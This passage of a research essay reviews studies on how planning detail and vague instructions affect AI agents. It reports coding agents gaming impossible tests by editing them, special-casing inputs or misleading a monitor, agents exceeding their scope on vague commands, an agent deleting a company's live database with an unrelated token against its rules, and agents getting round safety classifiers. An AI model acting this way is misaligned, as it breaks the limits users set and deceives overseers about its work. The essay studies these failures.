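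Suppose the task is to find out from "my files" how much a company spent on equipment in 2022. A plan that meets this standard has to name the tool that lists files, the folder, the tool that reads a file and the table with the figure, rather than just tell the executor to look in the annual report. But the planner doesn't know what the report is called. For such cases, the prompt requires a discovery step, such as listing the folder's contents. This step gives the executor the missing information, but often leaves it to judge how to use that information. If the folder contains a draft, a final report and a corrected version, for example, the executor has to choose one because the planner has already finished.

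Jiang and colleagues wanted this much detail to stop executors from asking the user for clarification. The planner may not write steps that need a file, an address or a password from the user. This suits an automated benchmark, where nobody can answer, but elsewhere it would rule out useful questions. Pu and colleagues' agents did far better on incomplete tasks once they could question a simulated user.

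The executor's prompt restores much of the discretion that the planner's prompt removes. The executor must follow the plan step by step, but if a tool call fails, it should try another tool or argument. If the plan doesn't supply a value, the executor should work it out or look it up without stopping to ask. Agre and Chapman's simple interpreter would have returned control to the planner at that point. Neither prompt limits what the executor may change or delete while it looks for an alternative, although its tools can include one that runs commands on the server. This omission becomes more serious when coding agents work on real systems.

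### What only the executor finds out

Jiang and colleagues estimate that the executor reads about 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes, and most of what it reads is tool output. In one set of runs on financial documents, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task and the executor read 239,071, which is 377 times as many. These ratios overstate how much new information the executor gets, because it rereads the whole transcript at every turn. If each of ten tool calls returns one page, the executor reads one page, then two, then three, and so on, for a total of 55 pages, of which only ten are different.

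The researchers use the ratio to explain why executors cost more to run. Although they don't draw this inference, the ratio also suggests that most of the information that turned up during the run reached only the executor, because the planner wrote its plan once, from the task and a list of tools, before any tool had run.

Changing the executor affected the results more than it should have if the plans had really left no judgment calls. With GPT-5.4 as the planner, MiniMax-M2.7 fixed 76.2% of the software bugs, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, fixed 11.8%. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.4's plans led to 80.4% success with MiniMax-M2.7 and 35.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude reached 79.1% with plans from GLM-5.1, so it wasn't simply a bad executor.

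To find out which role matters more, Jiang and colleagues replaced a small model with a larger one from the same family, in one role or in both. On financial documents, the team with small models in both roles succeeded 28.7% of the time. A larger executor raised this to 60.0%, while a larger planner lowered it to 20.0%. With larger models in both roles, it was 57.3%. Averaging over the two orders in which one could make the upgrades gives a gain of 34.3 points for the executor and a loss of 5.7 for the planner. The same calculation gives very different results in other fields:

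| Task | Larger planner (points) | Larger executor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | +29.0 | +3.0 |
| Software bugs | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| Tool use | −1.5 | +12.6 |
| Mathematics | −3.1 | +28.1 |
| Financial documents | −5.7 | +34.3 |

The two extremes fit what the planner and the executor can each find out. A medical question in this benchmark mostly requires choosing the right query to the records system, which a good planner can do from the question alone, but the answer to a financial question is in a document the planner hasn't read. Software bugs are harder to classify. When the researchers repeated the comparison with two larger commercial models, a better planner added 25.3 points and a better executor added 22.6.

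A better executor may do the work more skillfully without making any more decisions. Jiang and colleagues never varied the prompt, so their results can't show whether looser plans would have worked better or worse.

In one test, a third model reviewed the plan before the executor ran it. The reviewer checked that the plan covered the whole request, that each step named a real tool with usable arguments, and that later steps relied only on results from earlier ones. When GPT-5.4 reviewed GLM-5.1's plans for the tool-use tasks, success rose from 69.9% to 83.8%. When GLM-5.1 reviewed GPT-5.4's plans, success fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. Review seems to help when the reviewer is the better planner. A reviewer that knows no more about the files than the planner did can catch a missing argument, but not a wrong guess about what a file contains.

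### Four formats for the same plan

The fixed plans given to the web agent in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* were looser. For the standard format, a numbered list, the researchers told the planner to give high-level subtasks and not to specify mouse clicks, which the executor would work out.

The tasks came from WebArena, a set of self-contained websites that includes a shop and a map. The researchers first ran an agent without a separate planner on each of 381 tasks, five times with each of five models, to find tasks where a plan might make a difference. The agent failed all 25 attempts on 158 tasks, which became the hard set.

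They then compared the numbered list with three other formats. A checklist gives conditions to meet and leaves their order to the executor. Pseudocode is a simplified program, with loops and branches for cases such as a search that finds nothing. The third is a paragraph of advice. These formats differ in more than detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

Three models, paired as planner and executor in all nine combinations, tried every hard task five times with each plan format. Depending on the pairing and the format, they solved between 4 and 17 tasks (2.5% to 10.7%) at least once. No format was best for every pairing. Checklists did best when Qwen2.5-VL executed, whichever model planned. When Gemini 2.5 Flash executed, the numbered list did best with one planner, tied with the paragraph with another and did worse than pseudocode with the third. Many of these differences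 amount to a few tasks. For the best pairing, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, running from 7.0% to 10.8% for the numbered list and from 5.7% to 9.5% for the paragraph.

The researchers go too far in crediting planning with every success on the hard set. They reason that the agent without a planner had failed at all of those tasks, but a few more attempts without a plan would probably have solved some of them. They report that the set would have contained 188 tasks after one run per model, and that it was down to 158 and still shrinking when they stopped at five.

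A fixed plan did help the executor keep track of its progress. For comparison, an agent that rewrote its own plan at every step was asked to reduce a product's price by 10%. It worked out the right price but failed to save it, then took off another 10%, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. Even a coarse plan can prevent this kind of mistake if the executor knows which step it has reached.

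The researchers also tried 14 easy tasks, which every model had solved every time without a separate planner. They report that low-level plans sometimes made executors fail by tying them to exact words or sections, when a looser reading would have worked. An executor told to click "Order history", for example, might keep searching for those words on a site where the link is called "My orders".

The results barely show this problem, although it is plausible. Three models were tested with all four formats, each planning for itself. In 11 of these 12 combinations, the agent solved all 14 tasks at least once. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL, which solved 12 with the paragraph format. That format gives a paragraph of advice and is not the most low-level of the four.

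### Making one step in ten vaguer

In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested detail more directly by removing some of it. They adapted 100 requests and their plans from the UltraTool benchmark. For each step that needed a tool, the agent had to choose one from a library of 436. They then rewrote 10.5% of these steps in broader terms that were supposed to keep the intent. For example, "Search for files matching pattern" became "Find relevant files", and an instruction to create a file and write to it became "Perform file operation".

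The second rewrite loses a lot. Deleting a file is also a file operation, so the agent had to recover the missing meaning from the original request and the neighbouring steps. Three agents, all running on the model GPT-OSS-120B, tried both versions:

| Agent | Success with original plans | Success with vaguer plans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (ReAct) | 69.0% ± 2.0 | 65.0% ± 5.0 |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 69.3% ± 1.3 | 65.3% ± 0.7 |
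| Wei and colleagues' method | 79.7% ± 0.7 | 72.0% ± 2.0 |

ReAct is a common design in which the agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Its drop of four points could be due to chance, because the two ranges overlap. The other two drops are larger than their uncertainties. A loss of 7.7 points, or about eight requests in 100, is substantial for a change to one step in ten.

Wei and colleagues' method samples ten choices at each step and measures how much they differ. If the run fails, the method goes back to the step where the choices differed most and tries a different tool. The experiment detected failure by comparing the final result with the correct answer. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to supply another test of success.

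The disagreement could also help a planner find the steps that need more detail, although the researchers use it only to decide where to retry. If ten samples from the same executor name four different tools, the step probably leaves that executor a choice. Agreement is less informative. In a separate experiment with a small model, the executor chose a different tool from the reference plan in 50.7% of the steps with the least disagreement, compared with over 93% of those with the most.

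A different tool isn't always a mistake, though. That experiment used the researchers' own benchmark of 1,000 online-retail tools, many with similar functions. They examined 68 runs that had failed at first but succeeded after their method went back and changed a choice. In 51.5% of these, the new tool still differed from the one in the reference plan but produced an equivalent result. A plan that required the exact tool would have ruled out these acceptable choices.

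An executor with enough experience may not need the extra detail. On the same benchmark, a standard agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 29.3% of the time. With access to records of 50 similar tasks, it succeeded 86.3% of the time, although the plans were no more detailed. The records were unusually good preparation because they came from the same kinds of task and the same library of tools. Still, the gain is much larger than the loss from the vaguer steps, and it fits the earlier point that a grants officer needs less instruction than a first-time applicant.

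### Instructions to use now and instructions to keep

Details that are correct when a plan is written can be wrong later. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025) studied this in *How²*, using a crafting game based on Minecraft in which an agent has to combine items from an inventory with numbered slots. The agent could ask a teacher how to make something. The teacher knew what was in the inventory and answered at one of four levels of detail.

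Suppose the agent has to make a glass bottle. At the finest level, the teacher gives the exact moves, such as smelting the contents of slot I3 into slot I16. At the middle level, the teacher gives two subgoals, smelting glass and then crafting the bottle, and names the squares of the crafting grid where the glass has to go. This plan doesn't mention inventory slots, so the agent has to find the sand itself. At the coarsest level, the teacher describes the pattern in ordinary language, as a small V of glass.

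The agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded at about 20% of tasks without help. On a set of tasks with many repeats, and with a fresh answer every time, it succeeded at 58% with exact moves, 56% with subgoals and 51% with the loosest answers. The difference between exact moves and subgoals wasn't statistically significant.

Dagan and colleagues then had the agent store the answers and reuse them. Success fell to 32% with exact moves, 46% with subgoals and 41% with the loosest answers. The exact moves were as detailed as before, but slot I3 might now contain something other than sand, so an agent that copies the old instruction will smelt the wrong thing or nothing.

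The researchers solve this by rewriting an answer before storing it, replacing the slot with the item's name. The delivery robot's rules worked the same way, since "the nearest package" applies wherever the packages are. Such a description stays valid longer than a location, but the executor has to work out what it refers to each time.

When the agent first asked for help after taking three or more actions, every kind of answer except exact moves left it doing worse than if it hadn't asked. An agent that has already moved things around may need instructions for its current situation, and only the exact moves supplied these in full.

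### Whether the executor follows the plan

A detailed plan makes little difference if the executor doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, researchers had three models each write a plan and then act on it, one step at a time, with the plan available as text. A program compared the actions with the plan. It counted the plan as followed if every step that it could check appeared in the right order, with extra actions allowed in between. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the three models:

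| Benchmark | Plans followed in order | Success without a plan | Success with a plan as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.5–27.4% | 11.2–53.5% | 15.3–54.0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6% | 4.2–5.8% | 3.6–4.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12.1–25.4% | 12.7–38.4% | 12.6–36.0% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9% | 31.8–45.5% | 30.4–47.2% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the agents departed from most of their plans, and having a plan changed their success only a little. The headline range of 22% to 45% for those three benchmarks leaves out the lowest result, 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs.

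On ALFWorld, the agents followed 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% to 21.4% of those with six or seven. Some of this drop is expected, because a longer plan gives the executor more chances to deviate. An executor that follows each step 85% of the time would follow 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans, but the observed drop was steeper. Adding detail by adding steps may therefore make the executor less likely to follow the whole plan.

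These percentages are rough. The researchers asked two people to judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and the program agreed with them only weakly (0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two people agreed with each other about as poorly (0.35), so even a careful reader may not be able to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Departing from a plan may also be sensible, as it was for Agre and Chapman's game players. And an agent can succeed without paying much attention to its instructions, as those trained on coarse instructions in the simulated home sometimes did.

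The researchers also built separate programs that enforced four ways of planning. With the best program for each benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld and from 36.0% to 44.2% on software bugs. On ALFWorld, the best program wrote several plans, ran each one and picked the best result, so part of the gain came from extra attempts. When the researchers gave the ordinary agent three attempts as well, it still trailed by 11.7 to 38.1 points, depending on the model.

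Most of these programs did more than make an executor follow a plan. One revised the plan after every step, and another divided the task among several workers. The one that came closest to treating the plan as a program set the whole plan in advance and didn't allow replanning. On ALFWorld, it did worse than the program that kept revising with all three models, but on software bugs it did better with two of the three. Strict execution can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task and the model.

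### Wrong facts and displaced choices

More detail could lower success in two obvious ways. The planner may fill in facts it has no way of knowing, so the executor acts on wrong information. Or the detail may be correct but steer a capable executor away from a better approach it would have taken by itself.

The stored answers in *How²* are the best evidence that wrong facts do harm. Answers that gave exact moves were the most successful when they matched the inventory and the least successful when the agent reused them later. The teacher hadn't guessed the slot numbers, but outdated ones mislead an executor in the same way. A planner that has seen only a screenshot of the opening page runs a similar risk when it describes a page it hasn't reached.

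There is much less evidence that correct detail keeps an executor from making better choices of its own. Correct details usually helped. In the crafting game, fresh exact moves did at least as well as looser answers, and Wei and colleagues' agents did worse when some steps lost their detail. But the agents in both experiments had plenty to gain from instructions, so these results are weak evidence about an executor that already knows what to do. The 14 easy web tasks are closer to that case, and plans did almost no harm there.

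Success on Mind2Web fell for all three models when they had a plan as text. Displacement might explain the fall, but wrong guesses in the plans would explain it equally well, because the same model wrote and executed each plan and wrote it before getting any feedback. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* points out that Mind2Web tests whether an agent can predict the next action in a recording of someone using a website. An agent that follows a good plan can therefore also lose marks because the person in the recording took a different route.

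On this evidence, wrong facts in the plan are a better explanation than displacement. Displacement remains possible, and the equivalent tools in Wei and colleagues' benchmark show that a plan can rule out good alternatives. A proper test would give correct plans at several levels of detail to an executor that already does the task well without a plan.

Some of the models in these experiments are also old. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the three models that tried the hard web tasks came out in the first half of 2025. A stronger executor might check slot I3, find no sand there and look elsewhere, so wrong details would do less damage. But it would also have better ideas of its own than a weaker executor, and a detailed plan could keep it from using them.

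## Coding agents told to "fix the failing tests" or delete "the old one"

Programmers often give an AI system much less than a plan. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, may get a single line of instruction, such as "fix the failing tests" or "delete the old one". A colleague would usually know what was meant, but the instructions don't specify what counts as fixed or which one is old.

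### Four ways to turn a test green

In programming, a test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the expected answer. Testing software commonly shows a pass in green. Suppose an online shop has to add 20% tax to its prices, and a test expects a price of 100 to become 120. The shop's code leaves it at 100, so the test fails. An agent told to fix the failing tests could:

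- repair the code so that it adds the tax to every price
- special-case the tested input, by adding a line that returns 120 whenever the price is 100
- edit the test so that it expects 100
- delete the test

Any of these leaves no failing tests, but only the first makes the shop charge the right tax. The programmer wants working code. Passing tests are only evidence of that, and the agent can make them pass without fixing the code, so the instruction doesn't fully define success, though it seems to. On the demonic reading, under which the agent might pick any refinement the wording permits, the instruction fails as the one about the leather shoes did.

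The programmer can't just forbid the agent to change the tests, because tests can be wrong too. If the government has abolished the tax, the code is right and the agent should edit the test. The agent can't tell whether the code or the test is wrong unless it knows what the shop is supposed to charge.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A pass doesn't show which of the four things an agent did, so researchers usually have to read the code. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from the benchmark SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In their simplest example, the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test passes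 only if the function rejects 7. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so any pass shows that the agent violated the specification.

Some of the altered tests replaced one right answer with a wrong one ("one-off"). Others kept the right answer and also required a different one for the same input ("conflicting"). For the software bugs, the researchers dropped any task where the project's real fix or the unchanged code passed the altered tests. This left 349 bugs and 103 puzzles, each in both versions.

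GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, passed 76% of the one-off bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. In these runs, the researchers gave the agents the strictest instructions they tried: do not modify the tests, do not write code around them, and stop and explain if a test is flawed.

The models gamed the tests in different ways. On the conflicting bugs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got over 79% of their passes by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased the tested inputs, or had the code count its own calls so it could answer differently the second time. GPT-5 once built a value that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers. A rule against editing tests would prevent only the first of these methods.

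Zhong and colleagues also compared four prompts on the conflicting puzzles. In the loosest, they told the agent to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unchanged. In the next, they dropped the request to pass all the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still gamed more than 85% of the puzzles with either prompt. The strictest prompt, which explained what to do about a flawed test, brought o3 down to 33% and GPT-5 to 1%, from as high as 92%. None of the prompts significantly changed how well the models did on the original puzzles.

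The loosest prompt arguably isn't a fair test of misconduct, because it asks the agent both to follow the specification and to pass tests that contradict it. The strictest prompt removes that excuse, but it helped much less on the software bugs. GPT-5 gamed 66% of the conflicting bugs with a looser prompt and 54% with the strictest, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%.

### Newer models and harder problems

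The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025 or earlier. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for two 2026 models on a different set of impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% of the problems, or 37.5% when the prompt told it not to. Mythos Preview gamed 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

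Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reran a benchmark under stricter conditions and found that Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. It concludes that newer models game benchmarks far more than older ones, though it didn't see the same increase in GPT models. Capability is probably only part of the explanation. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, and that the institute thinks training methods substantially shape this behaviour.

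Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly all of the recent models in the study tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, models gamed the altered tests more often when the original bug was easy to fix. Both results can be right. Gui's problems could be solved honestly, so an agent had little reason to look for a shortcut until it got stuck. In *ImpossibleBench*, every honest attempt fails, and gaming the tests of a complicated project may require a good understanding of the code.

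Rates in ordinary use look far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in order to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This figure doesn't measure test-gaming, and one job can involve many completions, so it can't be compared directly with the benchmark figures. But a lower rate in ordinary use is plausible, because the benchmarks use tasks chosen to provoke the behaviour, whereas most everyday tasks have an honest solution within the agent's reach.

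### One model, three estimates

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate depended on what it did with the runs in which it had detected cheating:

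| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR considers none of the figures robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

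METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect these rates. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but says this did not change its conclusions.

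The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's work was the same. A programmer who checks only whether the tests pass is in effect using the last row of the table.

### Which one is the old one

With "delete the old one", the difficulty is instead knowing which one the user means, as with the old pair of shoes. Suppose a project has three branches (separate lines of work on the same code), any of which could be "the old one". Nobody has touched *login-2024* for two years, *login-fix* became redundant last week, and *release-old* is the version some customers still run.

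*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark for studying instructions like these. It has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, restarting a service or silencing an alert, based on documented accidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in how clear the intended action is (four levels), how certain the target is (four levels), and how far the damage from a mistake could spread, called the "blast radius" (two levels).

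Only the wording changed from one version to another. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, and a program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a safe success if the agent did what the user intended, touched nothing else and used no broader a command than necessary. When the agents acted, the target made an enormous difference:

| Result, among runs in which the agent acted | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
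|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Exceeded the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The last two rows overlap because a run can go wrong in both ways. Even with a named target, almost a third of these runs overstepped in some way, usually by doing too much. Vague intent did less harm than a vague target. Safe success fell from 50.9% with the clearest statement of intent to 29.4% with the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents can often recover from a vaguely worded action if they know what to act on.

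The agents rarely stopped because the target was vague. They acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named the target and in 59.5% when the instruction was vaguest.

Blast radius barely affected how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system. This similarity is partly reasonable, because an agent with a complete instruction to change a live system should carry it out. But the averages also include many instructions with vague targets, where a careful person would hesitate more over a live system, and the 1.5-point difference shows little sign of such hesitation.

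### Oversteps per action and per request

The paper's abstract says that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. That is the range for runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the oversteps come to between 27.0% and 46.3%, depending on which of the five configurations of model and harness one looks at. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

How two agents compare depends on which runs are counted. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in about 48%, so DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all its runs and Haiku in 27.0%. Someone deciding whether to trust an action an agent has taken needs the rate among runs in which it acted, while someone estimating the damage from a thousand vague requests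 needs the rate across all runs.

Two of the three models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and stronger models might guess less often or more accurately. All three ran without confirmation prompts, so nobody could stop a bad command. Ji and colleagues warn that their rates don't predict how many accidents happen when people approve each action. Approval may not prevent every accident, since the researchers cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but people who are used to approving them can easily miss a harmful one.

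Agents also exceeded the necessary scope more often when they worked through controls that many services share. They did so in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs in the two areas of this kind, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the seven areas where the right action changes one self-contained object, such as a branch or a build file. For example, an agent that edits a shared routing rule to redirect one service can redirect the others as well.

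### Why a missing target prompts a question

An agent that can't tell which of three branches the user wants deleted can look at them and ask, and the user can answer in one word. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often each time the request became vaguer, starting from one that named the target.

Vague purposes had a less consistent effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked a question in 30.2% of runs when the intent was stated most clearly. This rose to 33.9% and then 63.1% as the wording got vaguer, but fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. The researchers think a vague intent gives the agent nothing concrete to ask about. If the instruction is "tidy up the branches before the release", the agent can assume a plausible purpose, such as removing everything unused, and then nothing seems to be missing. They didn't test this explanation, and the agent still asked more often at the vaguest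 level than at the clearest, so vague purposes do prompt questions, though less reliably. A large blast radius prompts few questions because danger isn't a missing fact that the user can supply.

Whether an agent asks also depends on the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of its runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, alongside the tools for editing files and running commands.

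### What answers would recover

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, estimated how much such questions are worth. (Another group led by a Huang wrote the shoe-cleaning benchmark.) They prepared 48 computer tasks with complete instructions, then wrote versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the versions with information missing:

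| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

The researchers estimated the effect of answering the agents' questions without answering them. For each run in which an agent asked something, they substituted the average result that the same model and harness achieved on the same task with complete instructions. This assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent uses it perfectly, but it excludes any gain from questions the agent should have asked and didn't. Averaged over missing and ambiguous information, answers would add 15.3 points for goals, 8.1 for context, and only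 about 3 for constraints.

When the instructions lacked a goal or the right context, the agents mostly got stuck. When the instructions lacked the constraints, the agents finished as often as before, but they broke at least one constraint in every run they finished. This is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers gave the agents tools that violated the constraints, removed the warnings, and then scored the runs against the original constraints. Using a tool that nobody has forbidden is often reasonable, so this is a harsh measure of an agent's judgment. The result is still a good reason to state constraints in instructions, because the agents obeyed them in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete.

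Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three areas. This seems to contradict Pu and colleagues, who found that vague wording can do more harm than leaving something out. The conflict disappears for goals when the estimated answers are counted, because agents would then reach 36.6% success with a missing goal and 31.6% with an ambiguous one. A request that names a file but not what to do with it has an obvious gap. If the request instead asks for a suitable summary of the file, the agent can easily pick a kind of summary and carry on. Whether the gap is visible may matter more than the kind of discretion involved, which would also explain why agents ask about targets when they can see several candidates.

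### A deletion nobody asked for

A wrong guess can harm a company and its customers, as it did at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to pick up their cars.

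The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* gives more of Crane's account. The agent was supposed to fix a mismatch between login credentials in the staging environment, a separate system for testing changes. In an unrelated file, it found a token, or digital key, that gave it broad control over the company's Railway account. It used the token to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data as well, and Railway kept the backups in the same place. Recovery took more than 30 hours and relied on an older backup.

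HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the agent's written rules already prohibited guessing, as well as running destructive commands without an explicit request from the user. The agent listed the rules afterwards and admitted to breaking them. The press called this a confession, but a language model can write a plausible explanation of its mistake whether or not the explanation is correct. The rest of the story comes mainly from Crane, who had an interest in how people divided the blame among his company, Cursor and Railway.

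If his account is right, a clearer target would not have been enough to prevent the deletion. The task named the staging environment, and nobody asked the agent to delete anything. The agent decided to delete something to complete the task, and guessed that the effects would stay within staging.

Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5, a newer model, still caught attempts to get round restrictions, though very rarely. The model was trying to finish the user's task, much as the PocketOS agent was trying to fix a login problem when it deleted the volume.

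### What each remedy takes away

A user or developer who wants less guessing has several remedies, which remove different kinds of discretion:

| Remedy | Example | Discretion removed |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | "Add the 20% tax in the price function" | The means |
| A named target | "Delete the branch *login-2024*" | The target |
| Explicit prohibitions | "Don't change the tests" | Some of the limits, if the agent obeys |
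| A way to ask | A command that hands the task to a person | None in advance, but the agent can hand back a choice it notices |
| Permissions enforced outside the agent | Tests that the agent can't edit | Some of the limits, whether or not the agent obeys |

Giving more detail about the means often takes a lot of effort. To write "add the 20% tax in the price function", the programmer has to find the bug first, which is most of the work. Naming the target usually takes only a few words, and UnderSpecBench suggests that those words help more than detail about the means. But this doesn't help a user who hasn't looked at the branches and doesn't know their names.

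Prohibitions are also easy to add, but they don't always work. They worked almost every time in AM-Bench's complete instructions, and much less well on the software bugs in *ImpossibleBench*. A likely reason is that an agent could obey the rules and still finish the AM-Bench tasks, while obeying them in *ImpossibleBench* meant failing the tests. Prohibitions may be least reliable when the agent has no permitted way left to succeed.

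Giving agents a way to ask a person for help reduces this problem. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* already told agents to stop if a test was flawed, but the set-up kept returning failed attempts for another try. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate of gaming the conflicting bugs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option reduced performance on the original tasks relatively little. But it can only work if the agent notices the problem, and AM-Bench suggests that agents rarely notice an unstated limit.

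None of the five remedies fully settles how success is judged. To address this, the programmer can hide the deciding tests from the agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut gaming almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented edits, but an agent that can read a test can still write code that special-cases it.

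A second model can also review the work, with limited success. The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gamed puzzles but only 42% to 65% of the gamed bugs. In one run, an agent made the code prefer an outdated setting, which was the opposite of its task, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

Permissions limit what an agent can do regardless of what anyone has explained to it. Ji and colleagues recommend having the operating system intercept destructive commands and block them or require confirmation, regardless of why the model issued them. At PocketOS, a token limited to staging, or backups stored elsewhere, would have prevented most of the damage. But someone has to set the permissions, and they are often less specific than the instruction. An agent with permission to delete branches can delete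 *release-old* as easily as *login-2024*, so the user still has to say which branch to delete.

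## Open-ended steps such as "secure funding", and the proposal for planning services

A programmer can check whether an agent has deleted the right branch by looking at the project, but whether a plan to secure funding works depends on people outside the project, who may refuse or want something in return. AI agents tried a job of this kind in 2025, when the organisers of a public online experiment called the AI Village gave four language-model agents a computer each, access to the web and a shared chat room, and told them to raise money for charity.

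### Four agents and a charity

AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) includes a later message in which an organiser quotes the agents' one-sentence goal: "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". The agents had to pick the charity and all of the methods. The goal specified no amount at which the job would be done, and no limits on whom the agents could contact or what they could tell them.

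The agents chose Helen Keller International on the first day. They looked at cost-effectiveness figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to AI Digest's summary of the run, which was written by a language model and is labelled as possibly inaccurate. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors. According to the organisers' own account, Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the agents raised $1,481 for the first charity and $503 for the second in 30 days, working about two hours a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the most effective. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, held a question-and-answer session and sent out a press release.

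The agents had plenty of ideas but were bad at choosing among them. They spent so much time on documents and progress trackers that the organisers urged them to do something else. Visitors to the chat room got them to make a video game, watch cat videos and teach maths in Spanish. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors by email, it made up an address, and a person had to explain that debugging would not help because the address did not exist.

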